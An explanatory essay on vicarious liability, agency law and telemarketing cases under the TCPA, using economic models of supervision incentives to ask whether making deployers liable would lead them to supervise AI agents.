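# Liability for acts done on one's behalf, and whether it makes deployers supervise AI agents

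## What it means to answer for someone else's acts

On-behalf-of liability makes one party legally responsible for what another does for it. An employer pays for the damage its driver does on a delivery round, and a seller pays for the unlawful calls of a telemarketing firm it hired. Some of these rules come from statutes, and others from the common law, which judges have built up case by case. Many lawyers and economists expect such liability to encourage care as well as compensate victims, because a business that must pay for another party's wrongs has a reason to choose that party carefully and supervise it. Businesses now give some of the same work to AI agents, which are software systems built on an AI model that take actions (send, buy, call, edit, delete) with limited human direction. Would making those businesses liable lead them to supervise the agents better, or would it mostly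 move the cost into contracts and insurance policies?

A telemarketing case gives an ordinary example of a company answering for another firm's acts. In May 2009 Thomas Krakauer, whose telephone number had been on the US national Do-Not-Call registry since 2003, began to get sales calls for the satellite television company Dish Network. The calls came from a separate firm, Satellite Systems Network (SSN), whose whole business was making such calls for television providers. Krakauer sued Dish under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA), which lets people sue over repeated unlawful calls "by or on behalf of" a company. A jury found that SSN had acted as Dish's agent and awarded $400 a call. The trial judge tripled the award, bringing the judgment for 18,066 people to about $61 million. Judge Wilkinson upheld it for a federal appeals court in *Krakauer v. Dish Network, L.L.C.*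 (2019).

Now suppose that Dish had bought a calling product from a software company instead, loaded a list of numbers and a sales pitch, and left an AI agent to ring Krakauer. The legal scholar Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, describes AI agents as systems that can take an open-ended goal, plan how to reach it and use outside tools to carry out the plan. For Krakauer the call is the same nuisance, and it serves the same company. But SSN has dropped out, and with it a firm that had agreed to act for Dish and that Krakauer could also have sued. (Whether software can itself be an agent in the legal sense is a separate dispute.)

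The judgment against Dish settled who had to pay, but not who would supervise the callers afterward or whether that supervision would reduce unlawful calls. A company can pay a large judgment and change nothing, or hire a compliance department whose work never affects what the callers do.

### Whose fault, and whether fault matters

A person is directly liable for their own conduct, and vicariously liable when their relationship with a wrongdoer makes them answer for that person's wrong, even though they were not at fault themselves. *Vicarious Liability*, a chapter in an H2O open casebook, applies this distinction to companies, following section 7.03 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency. If managers set a careless policy, or hire or train staff carelessly, the company is directly liable for the resulting injury. If only a line worker is at fault, and may even have broken company rules, the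 injured person has to rely on vicarious liability to hold the company liable.

A defendant is liable for negligence only if it failed to take reasonable care, whereas strict liability applies however careful it was. The maker of a defectively manufactured product, for example, is usually strictly liable.

Vicarious liability often combines negligence and strict liability. If a delivery driver looks down at a phone and hits a cyclist, the cyclist must prove that the driver was negligent but doesn't need to prove anything about the employer's care. The employer is liable even if it chose and trained the driver carefully. Its liability is strict, even though it depends on the driver's negligence. The driver is liable too, since an agent in law stays liable for their own wrongs whether or not the principal is also liable, as H2O's *Tort Liability* (2024) explains. Claimants usually pursue the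 company because it has more money.

### The routes to a principal's liability

The standard American account of these rules is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of case law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. No legislature enacted it, but courts rely on it heavily. Under section 1.01, as worded in the institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), agency arises when one person "manifests assent" that another shall act on their behalf and subject to their control, and the other consents. The first person is called the principal, and the person or firm that agrees to act is the agent.

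An agent has **actual authority** to do something when the agent reasonably believes, based on what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it done. Section 7.04 makes the principal liable for wrongs within that authority. In H2O's example, a boss sends out a driver they know is terrible to deliver a pizza in an ice storm, and the boss is liable for any car the driver hits.

The principal need not state its wish explicitly. In Krakauer's case the trial judge told the jury that Dish could have consented by acquiescence, if it knew of similar earlier calls and did not object. The principal also need not control every detail of the work. When Christopher Bilek sued an insurer over robocalls by hired lead generators (firms that find likely customers), the trial court dismissed the claim, partly because Bilek had not alleged that the insurer controlled the timing, number or location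 of the calls. Judge Kirsch reversed that ruling in *Christopher Bilek v. Federal Insurance Company* (2021). The claim was plausible because Bilek had alleged that the insurer let the callers use its trade name, its approved scripts and its pricing information. Bilek still had to prove that the callers were the insurer's agents.

A claimant has a harder case when the chain of agents is longer. Under section 3.15, an agent may appoint a subagent only with actual or apparent authority to do so. Sampen (2026), in *Court Finds Insurer Not Liable for TCPA Subagent's Violation*, describes a case in which that authority was missing. The insurer Allstate allowed two of its insurance agents to hire telemarketers. They hired a firm called Transfer Kings, which passed the work to another firm, Atlantic, without telling the agents. Atlantic then made twelve calls to Robert Hossfeld, whose name was on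 Allstate's own do-not-call list. A federal appeals court held in June 2026 that Allstate was not liable. Maatman, Riley and Garippo (2026), in *Unanimous Seventh Circuit Panel Limits TCPA Liability For Downstream Telemarketers*, explain that authority to appoint is needed at every link in the chain, and Allstate had never given Transfer Kings any.

Under the doctrine of **apparent authority** (section 2.03), a principal can also be bound by acts it never authorized, if an outsider reasonably believes the agent has authority and that belief comes from something the principal said or did. Section 7.08 makes the principal liable for wrongs that this appearance of authority helps the agent commit or conceal. A shop owner who tells customers that a friend handles the bicycle sales is liable for the friend's lies about a bicycle. A caller who merely claims to represent an insurer creates no apparent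 authority, because the belief has to come from the insurer's own words or conduct. Hossfeld lost on this point as well. According to TCPAWorld's *ARE YOU IN GOOD HANDS?* (2026), Hossfeld offered no evidence that Allstate itself had done anything to suggest that Atlantic was calling for it.

**Ratification.** Under section 4.01, a principal can ratify an earlier act by affirming it, and the act then counts as if the agent had had actual authority. If an assistant buys a chandelier without permission and the employer keeps it, knowing how it was bought, the employer has ratified the purchase. Ratification is possible only if the person who acted was an agent or claimed to be one, and the principal knew the material facts or knowingly went ahead without them.

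A principal can't always avoid liability by choosing not to know what was done on its behalf. In *Kristensen v. Credit Payment Services Inc* (2018), a case about text messages advertising loans, Judge Ikuta explained that a principal who knows of facts that would lead a reasonable person to investigate, and who ratifies without investigating, takes the risk of what an investigation would have found. But the marketing company knew only that its contractor might advertise by text message, which Ikuta found too common to be a warning sign. The contract required compliance with the TCPA, and the company had no further duty to check. So a firm that sees little of what is done for it has a fair chance of avoiding liability through ratification, provided nothing alarming reaches it.

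**Respondeat superior** (Latin for "let the master answer") is the employer's liability for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their employment. Under section 7.07, that scope covers work the employer assigned and conduct subject to the employer's control, such as a courier running a red light on the way to a customer. It excludes an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer, such as taking the van to burgle a house. The employer can be liable without having authorised the particular act or even known of it, so respondeat superior is much broader than ratification.

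Section 7.06 covers a smaller group of cases, in which the law or a contract gives the principal a personal duty to protect others. A landlord with such a duty to keep a staircase safe still has it after hiring a repair firm.

### Employees and independent contractors

Respondeat superior applies to employees. Under section 7.07, an agent counts as an employee if the principal has the right to direct the "manner and means" of the work, whether or not the principal uses that right. An independent contractor agrees to produce a result and decides how to produce it. For example, a restaurant can tell its cook how to work, but an electrician it hires to fix the lights decides how to fix them.

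The usual justification follows from that difference. Someone who can direct how the work is done can often prevent the accident, while a contractor runs its own business, often knows the work better than the customer does, and can price the risk into its fee. Another concern is evasion. Dalley's *A Theory of Agency Law* starts from the premise that people should not escape the consequences of their choices by acting through agents.

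It can be hard to tell an employee from a contractor. In *Charles Jones v. Royal Administration Services* (2018), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered whether Royal was liable for calls made by another firm's telemarketers, who sold its vehicle service contracts. The law firm Klinedinst recounts that Royal approved the scripts, issued guidelines and once suspended the telemarketing firm over suspected violations. But Royal did not set the telemarketers' hours or sales quotas, and it had no control over a call until the telemarketer decided to pitch a Royal product. The court held that Royal had too little control over the manner and means of the telemarketers' work to be vicariously liable.

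A firm can be vicariously liable for a contractor's acts, because a contractor can also be an agent. Royal might have been liable for its telemarketers' unlawful calls if they had had actual authority to make them, but the court found they did not. The label in the contract does not settle whether a contractor is also an agent. Dish argued that the contract defining its relationship with SSN should outweigh the evidence of how the two firms worked together, and Wilkinson replied that firms wanting the benefits of an independent contractor relationship "have to actually have one".

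### Careless hiring and careless supervision

A principal can also be liable for its own carelessness in choosing or overseeing an agent. This is direct liability, under section 7.05. H2O gives the example of a pizza shop that hires a driver it knows to drive blindfolded. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, distinguish negligent hiring, which is taking someone on without reasonable checks, from negligent supervision, which is failing to monitor or control them reasonably afterwards. The care required depends on the danger, and they suggest that an AI agent that draws up plans for a public library and orders the materials needs closer supervision than one that books a holiday.

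A firm that supervised reasonably will defeat a claim of negligent supervision, but its supervision is not a defense to a vicarious claim, even if it prevented other accidents. A firm can face both claims over the same call.

### What counts as supervision

For the purposes of these rules, supervision means choosing the agent, setting its limits, watching what it does, and correcting or stopping it. The same activities apply when the agent is an AI. Each should leave evidence that an outsider with access to the firm could look for.

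| Activity | Signs of it with a hired calling firm | Signs of it with an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing | Someone checked the firm's complaint history before signing; the company turned some bidders away | Staff ran trial calls before buying; they rejected products that failed |
| Setting limits | Approved scripts; rules on whom to call and when | A block on registered numbers; a daily cap on calls; no access to payment data |
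| Watching | A manager listens to sample recordings and compares dialled numbers with the registry | Staff read call logs, or a second system flags odd calls and a person looks at them |
| Correcting or stopping | Retraining, suspension, an end to the contract | New instructions, fewer permissions, a shutdown |

Allstate shows two of these in practice. It kept a list of telemarketing vendors that its insurance agents could not use, according to Mondaq's *Allstate faces liability for agents calls*, and after investigating the Hossfeld calls it barred its insurance agents from hiring Transfer Kings or Atlantic. Setting limits takes more thought than it seems to. Kolt imagines a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The user has set a goal but hardly any limits, so the AI agent has to decide for itself what else is off limits.

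Some supervision changes what the agent does, and some only leaves a record. A manager who hears an unlawful pitch and has the script rewritten changes what callers say. If the manager only files the recording, the pitch stays the same, though the recording may help a claimant prove a case or help the company look diligent. Dish had told SSN to follow the law, but the trial judge called those instructions "empty words", finding that Dish had done nothing to monitor whether SSN complied. An assessment of supervision therefore has to consider what callers did differently because of the policies, training certificates and logs, not just how many there were.

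Even a real change in a company's behaviour may not prevent most of the harm. If the company stops calling people who complain but keeps calling everyone else on the registry, it will get fewer complaints, while most of the unlawful calls continue.

### Developer, deployer and user

With SSN it was fairly clear who could have supervised. With an AI agent, the four activities are divided among several parties. The developer builds the AI model or the AI agent product. These may be two companies, so Gabison and Xian separate model providers from agent providers. The deployer is the business that uses the agent for its own purposes. The user gives the agent instructions, and may be an employee of the deployer, a customer on the deployer's website, or a private individual with no deployer in between.

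In the imagined version of Krakauer's call, a software company is the developer, Dish is the deployer, and the user is the Dish marketing employee who typed in the pitch. Krakauer is none of these and never agreed to anything. The developer can build in a check against the registry but may never learn whom Dish calls. Dish can choose another product, restrict the list or switch the AI agent off, though it probably cannot alter the underlying model. The marketing employee can write a better instruction, within the permissions Dish and the developer allow.

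## Why liability for others is expected to produce supervision

The argument that liability for others leads to supervision treats the principal as a business comparing costs. It depends on five premises:

- The principal can affect what the agent does.
- The principal will bear the loss if the agent causes harm.
- Someone will trace the harm to the principal and sue.
- Supervision costs less than the harm it prevents.
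- Supervising does not itself raise the principal's liability.

If all five hold, the principal gains by supervising even if it cares nothing for the victims.

Suppose a chemical company pays a hauler to take its waste to a licensed site, and the law makes the company liable if the hauler dumps the waste in a river instead. Each dumping would cause $1,000,000 of damage. The chance of a dumping in any year is 5% if nobody supervises the hauler, and 2% if the company puts trackers on the trucks and compares the site's receipts with the loads that left the factory. These checks cost $20,000 a year.

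The expected loss is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability, which is $50,000 a year without supervision and $20,000 with it. A company that pays for every dumping saves $30,000 in expected damages by spending $20,000 on supervision, for a net gain of $10,000.

Now suppose that only half of the losses reach the company, perhaps because some victims never sue. Supervision then saves it $15,000 and still costs $20,000, so it does not pay, although it would prevent just as much damage to the river. In general, the company gains by supervising if

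share of losses it pays × fall in the chance of harm × size of the harm > cost of supervision.

With these numbers, the company has to expect to pay more than two-thirds of the losses before it will supervise.

### Agents who cannot pay

One reason to make the company liable as well as the hauler is that the hauler may not have the money to pay damages. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analyses injurers who are judgment-proof, meaning that they cannot pay in full the damages they owe. An injurer with $30,000 of assets treats a $100,000 judgment as if it were a $30,000 one, because it has nothing more to lose. If the hauler in the example owns $200,000, cutting the chance of a dumping from 5% to 2% saves it only $6,000 a year in expected damages, so it will not spend $20,000 on the reduction.

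Shavell considers several remedies, including compulsory insurance, minimum asset requirements, safety regulation and criminal penalties. Another remedy is to extend liability to a party with some relationship to the injurer, as vicarious liability does. Shavell expects this to reduce risk to the degree that the other party has its own assets at stake and can control the injurer's conduct.

If the hauler could pay, the choice of whom to sue might make little difference. Sykes (1984) explains in *The Economics of Vicarious Liability* that a principal and an agent can decide by contract which of them will bear a loss. (Sykes uses both terms more broadly than the law does, and counts every independent contractor as an agent.) If the law holds only the hauler liable, the company can promise to cover the hauler's judgments, and if the law holds the company liable, the hauler can promise to repay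 the company. As long as the hauler can pay any judgment and the contract costs little to make and enforce, the two firms can reach the same arrangement under either rule, and the hauler has the same reason to be careful. Lewis Kornhauser had reached the same conclusion in *An Economic Analysis of the Choice Between Enterprise and Personal Liability for Accidents* (1982).

Many agents could not pay a large judgment, though, and Sykes points out that principals can profit from this. If only the hauler is liable, the company may prefer a hauler with few assets and no insurance, because neither firm will pay for most of the damage and they can share the saving. The business also grows too large, because its prices leave out part of the harm it does. Making the company liable removes that advantage if the two firms together have enough assets. Contracts can also be costly. Sykes cites evidence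 that principals very rarely use their legal right to recover damages from their agents.

How much the principal can do about the risk depends on what it can observe. If the company can cheaply check where the trucks go, it can tell the hauler to use the licensed site and withhold the fee if a truck goes elsewhere. Sykes finds that vicarious liability works best in this situation. If the company learns only that dumping has happened, it has to rely on a bonus for a year without dumping or a penalty after dumping occurs. A penalty adds nothing if the dumping would bankrupt the hauler anyway, and a bonus big enough to influence the hauler may cost more than its services are worth.

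Sykes suggests that vicarious liability could make an unobserved agent less careful. Liability makes agents more expensive to use, so principals may offer them less, and an agent who earns less has less to lose. Kornhauser had called an earlier version of this argument mistaken, because a principal who could get the work done for less pay would already have cut the pay. Sykes replied that this assumes agents have no bargaining power. Still, Sykes expects the effect to be small and doubts that it often outweighs the benefit of having less of the risky activity. Sykes also notes that many accidents come from momentary carelessness, which financial incentives may hardly affect.

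Legal scholars also treat the principal's influence as central. DeMott (1997) considers the principal's ability to shape its agents' incentives a significant justification for vicarious liability. But if control makes a firm liable, the firm can give up influence to avoid liability, for instance by keeping its distance from a contractor.

### The organization's advantage

Justice Blackmun made a similar argument in *American Soc'y of Mechanical Eng'rs v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982), writing for the majority of the U.S. Supreme Court. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a nonprofit with more than 90,000 members, wrote a safety code for boilers that 46 states had adopted. Volunteers from industry did much of the work of interpreting it. One of them, John James, was vice chairman of the subcommittee on devices that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. He was also a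 vice president of McDonnell & Miller, which dominated the market for those devices.

In 1971 a smaller competitor, Hydrolevel, won over one of McDonnell & Miller's important customers. James and the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, then helped draft a letter asking ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay, like Hydrolevel's, met the code. ASME's staff passed the letter to Hardin, who wrote a reply that in effect declared the device unsafe. A staff member signed it without checking and sent it on ASME's stationery. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen used the reply to turn customers away from Hydrolevel.

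In Hydrolevel's antitrust suit against ASME, the Court held that ASME was liable for what its volunteers did with apparent authority, even if they acted only to help their own employers. Blackmun accepted that holding the volunteers personally liable would have some deterrent effect, but wrote that "only ASME can take systematic steps" to make such conduct unlikely among all its agents. ASME had argued that it should be liable only for acts it ratified. Blackmun answered that this rule would let ASME avoid liability by remaining ignorant, and would give it a reason "to do as little as possible to oversee its agents".

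ASME changed its procedures because of the suit. It began to publish its written answers to technical inquiries, and in a few cases a review led it to issue a correction. Blackmun took this as evidence that ASME was in the best position to prevent such abuses. The changes are good evidence that a lawsuit can lead an organization to watch its agents more closely and correct them. But the opinion has no figures on whether fewer volunteers abused their positions afterward, and a single defendant cannot show how organizations usually respond.

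Justice Powell, dissenting with two other justices, thought that an association had no adequate way to protect itself. ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 inquiries a year about the boiler code alone, and its members did not work under a chain of command like that of a business. Powell suggested that ASME might stop answering inquiries. That would prevent false answers but also deprive boiler makers and their customers of honest ones.

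The case also shows how easily a wrong can stay hidden. After the *Wall Street Journal* wrote about Hydrolevel's troubles in 1974, an ASME committee investigated and decided that all the officials had acted properly. It never discovered James's involvement in the original letter. That became public only when he testified before a Senate subcommittee in 1975, and Hydrolevel sued within a few months.

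### How monitoring can raise liability

So far the example has assumed that supervision only makes dumping less likely. But trackers and receipts also leave records, which can later show whose waste is in the river. Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, argued that strict liability can discourage monitoring for this reason. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, restate and develop the argument. They focus mainly on deliberate wrongdoing by a company's employees, but extend their conclusions to any principal-agent relationship.

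Arlen and Kraakman distinguish two effects of monitoring. The deterrent effect lowers the firm's expected liability, because fewer agents do wrong when they are likely to be caught. The liability enhancement effect raises it, because the authorities are more likely to detect the wrongs that still occur. A firm will not monitor if the liability enhancement effect is larger than the deterrent effect.

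Suppose investigators can trace a dumping to the chemical company 30% of the time if the company does not monitor and 90% of the time if it does.

| | Chance of a dumping | Chance of tracing it | Expected liability on $1,000,000 of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | 5% | 30% | $15,000 |
| Monitoring | 2% | 90% | $18,000 |

Monitoring now raises the company's expected liability by $3,000 a year, so the company would refuse it even if it were free. The river's users lose $30,000 a year of protection as a result. Higher damages would not help. If the court tripled them, the company's expected liability would be $45,000 without monitoring and $54,000 with it, which gives the company an even stronger reason not to monitor. With these chances of harm, monitoring reduces the company's expected liability only if the chance of tracing with monitoring stays below 75%.

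The concern has some basis in practice. Arlen and Kraakman mention the investment firm Princeton Newport, where the government found evidence of alleged wrongdoing in the firm's own documents and recorded telephone calls. Only policing, their term for measures that raise the chance of catching wrongdoers, such as monitoring, investigating and reporting, exposes the firm in this way. They call a measure preventive if it makes wrongdoing harder or less rewarding without making it easier to detect, as a locked store of chemicals does.

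Strict liability can also tempt a firm to announce monitoring and not carry it out. If the truck drivers believe the company has installed trackers when it hasn't, the chance of dumping is 2% and the chance of tracing it is still 30%. The company's expected liability drops to $6,000, and it spends nothing on monitoring. Drivers who work this out will ignore the announcement, and the chance of dumping goes back to 5%. Arlen and Kraakman call this a credibility problem. It is worst for promises to investigate or report, because a firm has to keep them after the damage is done, when doing so only adds to its liability.

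### Reduced penalties for firms that monitor

Arlen and Kraakman propose combining strict liability with a duty to monitor, investigate and report. Under this "composite regime", a firm pays a high penalty if it neglects these duties and a lower one if it fulfills them. The lower penalty is still substantial, because it equals the harm divided by the probability of detection to make up for undetected wrongs.

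In the example, a company that monitors would pay $1,000,000 divided by 0.9, or about $1.11 million, for each dumping traced to it. Its expected liability would be $20,000 a year, which equals the expected harm that monitoring fails to prevent. Adding the cost of monitoring brings its total to $40,000 a year. A company that does not monitor has a 1.5% chance each year of causing a dumping and being caught (5% × 30%), so the higher penalty must exceed about $2.67 million ($40,000 ÷ 1.5%) to make monitoring cheaper. Triple damages would be enough here if they applied only to companies that did not monitor.

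Keeping careful firms partly liable makes them consider the harm they still cause when they decide how much waste to produce, and gives them a reason to take precautions no court has required. A compliance defence, which reduces or removes liability for a firm with reasonable preventive procedures, would lose both benefits if it removed liability completely. According to Corporate Crime Reporter's *NYU Law Professor Jennifer Arlen on Corporate Crime and Prosecutorial Discretion*, Arlen opposes a corporate compliance defence but supports agreements in which prosecutors defer or drop charges against a company.

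Lawmakers have tried versions of both approaches. Since 1991 the US Sentencing Guidelines have reduced the penalties of convicted organizations that carried out certain compliance duties. By the end of 1996 at least 18 states had some form of privilege for environmental audits, which let companies keep the results of their own inspections out of court. A privilege limits the extra liability a company risks by monitoring, but Arlen and Kraakman object that it can also keep the evidence from being used against the employees responsible. They conclude that neither the guidelines nor the privileges gave companies adequate incentives to monitor, investigate and report.

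### Vicarious liability or negligent supervision

Reasonable supervision is a defense only to the negligence claim. But in the simplest version of the example, where the company can pay damages in full and investigators trace every dumping, the company will pay for the $20,000 of checks under either rule.

The two rules have different effects if the company cannot pay in full. Suppose it has only $500,000 in assets. Under strict vicarious liability, supervision reduces its expected payments from $25,000 to $10,000, and the $15,000 saving is less than the cost of supervision. Under a negligence rule, supervision reduces them from $25,000 to nothing, which saves more than supervision costs. Shavell proves a general version of this result. The incentive is stronger under negligence because proper care ends the liability altogether, while under strict liability care only makes the injurer less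 likely to have to pay. A company with very few assets will not supervise under either rule. In the example, it needs assets of more than $400,000 for supervision to be worthwhile under negligence, compared with about $667,000 under vicarious liability.

A negligence rule also reduces the risk that monitoring will expose the firm to liability, because a company that monitors properly owes nothing for the dumpings it uncovers. If monitoring were free, the company whose chance of being traced rises from 30% to 90% when it monitors would do so under negligence but not under strict liability. If monitoring cost $20,000 a year, the company would refuse even under negligence, because its expected liability without monitoring is only $15,000. Damages would have to exceed about $1.33 million for it to monitor at that cost.

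Strict liability limits the amount of a dangerous activity better than negligence does. Suppose the process that creates the waste earns the company $30,000 a year before it pays for supervision or damages. Even with supervision, the process costs $20,000 in checks and $20,000 in expected damage to the river. Under vicarious liability the company bears the full $40,000 and closes the process down. Under negligence it pays for the checks, keeps $10,000 in profit and leaves the river's users with the remaining damage.

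The choice also depends on what courts can find out. A court can usually tell whether a firm investigated a complaint or reported a wrong, and it can check a brokerage's recordings to see whether the firm recorded every call. A court would find it much harder to judge how carefully a manager listened to the recordings, or whether a bonus plan rewards good work or encourages staff to break the rules. Arlen and Kraakman expect courts to assess equipment such as cameras and tape recorders more accurately than human effort. The same difficulty would arise with an AI agent, whose activity logs may be easy to produce in court even if nobody read them carefully.

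If courts set the standard for monitoring too low, firms will monitor too little, and if they set it too high, firms will waste money on monitoring. Even if courts are right on average, firms may choose badly when they can't predict what a court will require. Under strict liability, a court does not have to decide how a firm should have hired, paid or organized its staff. The firm, which usually has better information, makes those decisions and pays if they turn out badly. Arlen and Kraakman therefore generally prefer strict liability for preventive measures and a duty of care for monitoring and reporting.

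### What each premise predicts

Evidence from real firms can support some of the premises and contradict others. For example, if firms supervise more after a change in the law but their agents do as much harm as before, the financial incentive increased supervision, but the extra supervision did not reduce harm.

| Premise | What should happen if it is true | What may happen if it is false |
|---|---|---|
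| The principal can affect the agent's conduct | Agents cause less harm once supervision increases, especially where the principal can cheaply see their work | Firms pay damages or abandon the activity, while the agents still at work do as much harm as before |
| The principal will bear the loss | Firms with more of their own money at stake supervise more | Risky work moves to firms that cannot pay, or firms pass the cost to others and supervise no more than before |
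| Someone will trace the harm and sue | Supervision increases when lawsuits become easier to bring | Firms attend to the people likely to complain or sue, and hidden harm continues |
| Supervision costs less than the harm it prevents | Firms adopt cheap and effective checks first, and add others as damages rise | Firms accept an occasional judgment as a cost of business, or do less of the activity |
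| Supervising does not raise liability | Firms monitor, investigate and keep records without any promise of leniency | Firms avoid creating records or only claim to monitor, until the law reduces penalties for those that really do |

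## What "on behalf of" means in telemarketing law

A seller has a financial reason to supervise its telemarketers only if the law makes it liable for their calls. In the United States, that depends largely on how courts read "on behalf of" in the TCPA.

### The statute and the sales rule

Section 227(c) of the U.S. Code's *Restrictions on use of telephone equipment*, part of the TCPA, protects people who object to sales calls, including those on the national Do-Not-Call registry. Under section 227(c)(5), a person can sue after getting more than one unlawful call within twelve months "by or on behalf of the same entity". The claimant can recover any actual monetary loss or up to $500 for each violation, whichever is greater, and the court may award up to three times as much if the violation was willful or knowing. A defendant owes nothing if it took due care to set up and carry out "reasonable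 practices and procedures" to prevent such calls.

Section 227(b) covers robocalls (calls with an artificial or prerecorded voice), some automatically dialed calls, and unsolicited advertising by fax. People can also sue under it for their actual loss or a flat $500 per violation, and courts can likewise triple the award. But section 227(b) does not include the words "on behalf of" or the defense for careful firms.

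The Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) Telemarketing Sales Rule (TSR) has a separate ban with different wording. *Abusive telemarketing acts or practices*, in the government's online edition of its regulations (eCFR), makes it a violation for a seller "to cause a telemarketer to engage in" certain conduct, such as calling registered numbers. DISH Network's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, its request for Supreme Court review, says the trial judge in a federal case against the company held that a seller causes a violation if it retains the telemarketer and authorizes it to market the seller's products. On that view, the government does not have to prove that the telemarketer was the seller's agent.

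The TSR also has a safe harbor for do-not-call violations. To qualify, a firm needs written procedures, trained staff, its own list of people not to call, and a process that screens numbers against a copy of the registry no more than 31 days old. The unlawful call must also have been an error. Finally, someone must monitor and enforce compliance with the procedures, but the rule allows the telemarketer to do this, so a seller could meet this condition without supervising its callers itself.

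### Three readings of the phrase

Two lawsuits raised the question of what "on behalf of" means. In 2007 Philip Charvat sued EchoStar, whose satellite television business Dish now runs. His suit concerned 30 calls, 27 of them recordings, from telemarketers selling EchoStar's programming. The trial court applied Ohio agency law and ruled for EchoStar because its retailers decided how to market the service and whom to call. In 2009 the federal government and four states sued Dish in Illinois over similar calls. The Illinois judge gave "on behalf of" its ordinary meaning and did not require a formal agency relationship. That judge and the appeals court in Charvat's case referred the question to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which administers the TCPA.

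The FCC's *Declaratory Ruling* (2013) sets out the competing arguments. California, Illinois, North Carolina and Ohio proposed a benefit test, under which a call is on a seller's behalf if it is in the seller's interest or helps the seller. The four states, Charvat and the FTC all relied on dictionary definitions.

Dish mainly argued that the TCPA applies only to the business that places the call. If "on behalf of" extended liability to anyone else, Dish said, it should cover only calls the seller had directed, knowing that a particular consumer would receive them. Dish suggested agency law as a further alternative, and the FCC adopted it. The tests can give different answers on the same facts.

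| What happened | Benefit test | Agency test | Direction test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seller hands a telemarketer a list of registered numbers and tells it to call them | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| An authorized telemarketer picks registered numbers itself, and the seller finds out and does nothing | Liable | Probably liable | Not liable |
| A telemarketer exceeds the seller's limits, and the seller has no reason to suspect it | Liable | Liable only if the seller made the calls look authorized | Not liable |
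| A stranger promotes the product without the seller's knowledge | Liable | Not liable | Not liable |

Under the direction test, a seller does best if it never learns whom its telemarketers call. Dish moved away from that test in a December 2011 letter to the FCC, accepting that a seller could be liable if it supplied the call lists, or if it knew of repeated violations and failed to take reasonable measures. The benefit test has the opposite fault because it makes sellers liable for calls they had no way to prevent.

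### What the FCC decided

The FCC began with the word "initiate", because the TCPA and its rules forbid people to initiate certain calls. The states argued that a seller initiates a call by paying for it, since nobody would make the call otherwise. The FCC thought this too broad, because a manufacturer would then initiate every call a shop made about its products. The FCC concluded that a person initiates a call by taking the steps needed to physically place it. A seller might still be directly liable if it gave specific and comprehensive instructions on the timing and manner of a call.

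A seller that does not initiate a call can still be vicariously liable for it. The FCC reasoned that courts usually read federal statutes that create a right to sue for damages as including ordinary agency law, unless Congress has indicated otherwise. It applied this reasoning to both section 227(b) and section 227(c), although only section 227(c) contains the words "on behalf of". Dish had argued that Congress must have left the phrase out of section 227(b) on purpose. The FCC replied that the phrase might extend liability beyond agency law, so its absence did not rule out liability under ordinary agency law.

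The FCC also rejected Dish's claim that agency law applies only when the seller has immediate direction and control. A seller can be liable through apparent authority or ratification too.

#### Why the seller?

The FCC's policy argument is close to Shavell's point about judgment-proof injurers. Telemarketers are often insolvent, abroad or impossible to identify, so a consumer who can sue only the telemarketer may get nothing. Consumers told the FCC that callers hid their identity and named the seller only after someone showed interest. Suing telemarketers one at a time would be slow even if they could pay, because a seller may have thousands of them. The FCC concluded that the seller "is in the best position to monitor and police" its telemarketers, and that potential liability would give it the right incentives.

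The FTC, the states and the telemarketing industry's own trade association all agreed that sellers are well placed to do this. There was much less evidence that sellers would respond to liability. Three people with experience of TCPA disputes said that unlawful calls stopped once lawsuits gave sellers a reason to act. The sellers might have disciplined their telemarketers, or only told them to stop calling those people. The FCC had no figures to determine which had happened.

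The trade association, then called the American Teleservices Association, wanted liability to depend on how well the seller had overseen its vendors, judged by how far it examined a vendor's compliance practices before hiring it, how actively it monitored the calls, and what specific instructions it gave. A seller that stayed actively involved would not be liable for violations that were not its fault. This amounts to a negligence rule. It would reward sellers for choosing vendors carefully, setting limits on them and watching their work, though none of the three factors covers whether the seller stopped a vendor that broke the law. It would also leave a consumer with no one to collect from if the seller had been careful and the telemarketer was bankrupt.

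The FCC did not adopt the proposal. Careful oversight can still help a seller, because it can support the statutory defense to do-not-call claims and because liability under agency law sometimes depends on what the seller knew.

Dish warned that broader liability would be "unpredictable, unlimited and uncontrollable". Its rival DIRECTV predicted that sellers would stop using independent retailers, and that telemarketers would take less care if they could shift liability to the seller. The FCC answered that telemarketers would remain liable alongside the seller, and that sellers would choose telemarketers more carefully and drive persistent violators out of business. Sellers could protect themselves by selecting and monitoring telemarketers with reasonable diligence, and by adding indemnity clauses to their contracts.

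Monitoring telemarketers can prevent unlawful calls, while an indemnity only changes who pays for them. An indemnity is also worth little if the telemarketer cannot pay, and the FCC had just cited telemarketers' lack of money as a reason for making sellers liable.

#### Shops, scripts and computer access

To show where broad liability might lead, Dish asked whether Sony would be liable if an employee of a big-box store such as Best Buy made an unlawful call about a Sony television. The FCC replied that a store reselling televisions it has bought is selling on its own account, so Sony is not the seller. Dish's retailers, by Dish's own description, instead took customers' orders and entered them into Dish's computer system.

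The FCC gives such access as an example of evidence for apparent authority, along with access to detailed pricing or customer information, permission to use the seller's trade name, and the seller's approval of the telemarketer's scripts. In the FCC's view, a seller faced with such evidence should have to prove that a reasonable consumer would not have taken the telemarketer for its authorized agent. The FCC would also hold a seller responsible if the seller knew or should have known of its telemarketer's violations and "failed to take effective steps within its power" to stop them.

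The FCC concluded that a seller is not liable merely because it benefits from a telemarketer's acts. But the agency saw no reason to excuse a seller that had authorized a telemarketer to market its goods, because the authorization lets the seller oversee the telemarketer, "even if that power to supervise is unexercised". If courts applied that sentence literally, sellers would be liable for most of the telemarketers they hire.

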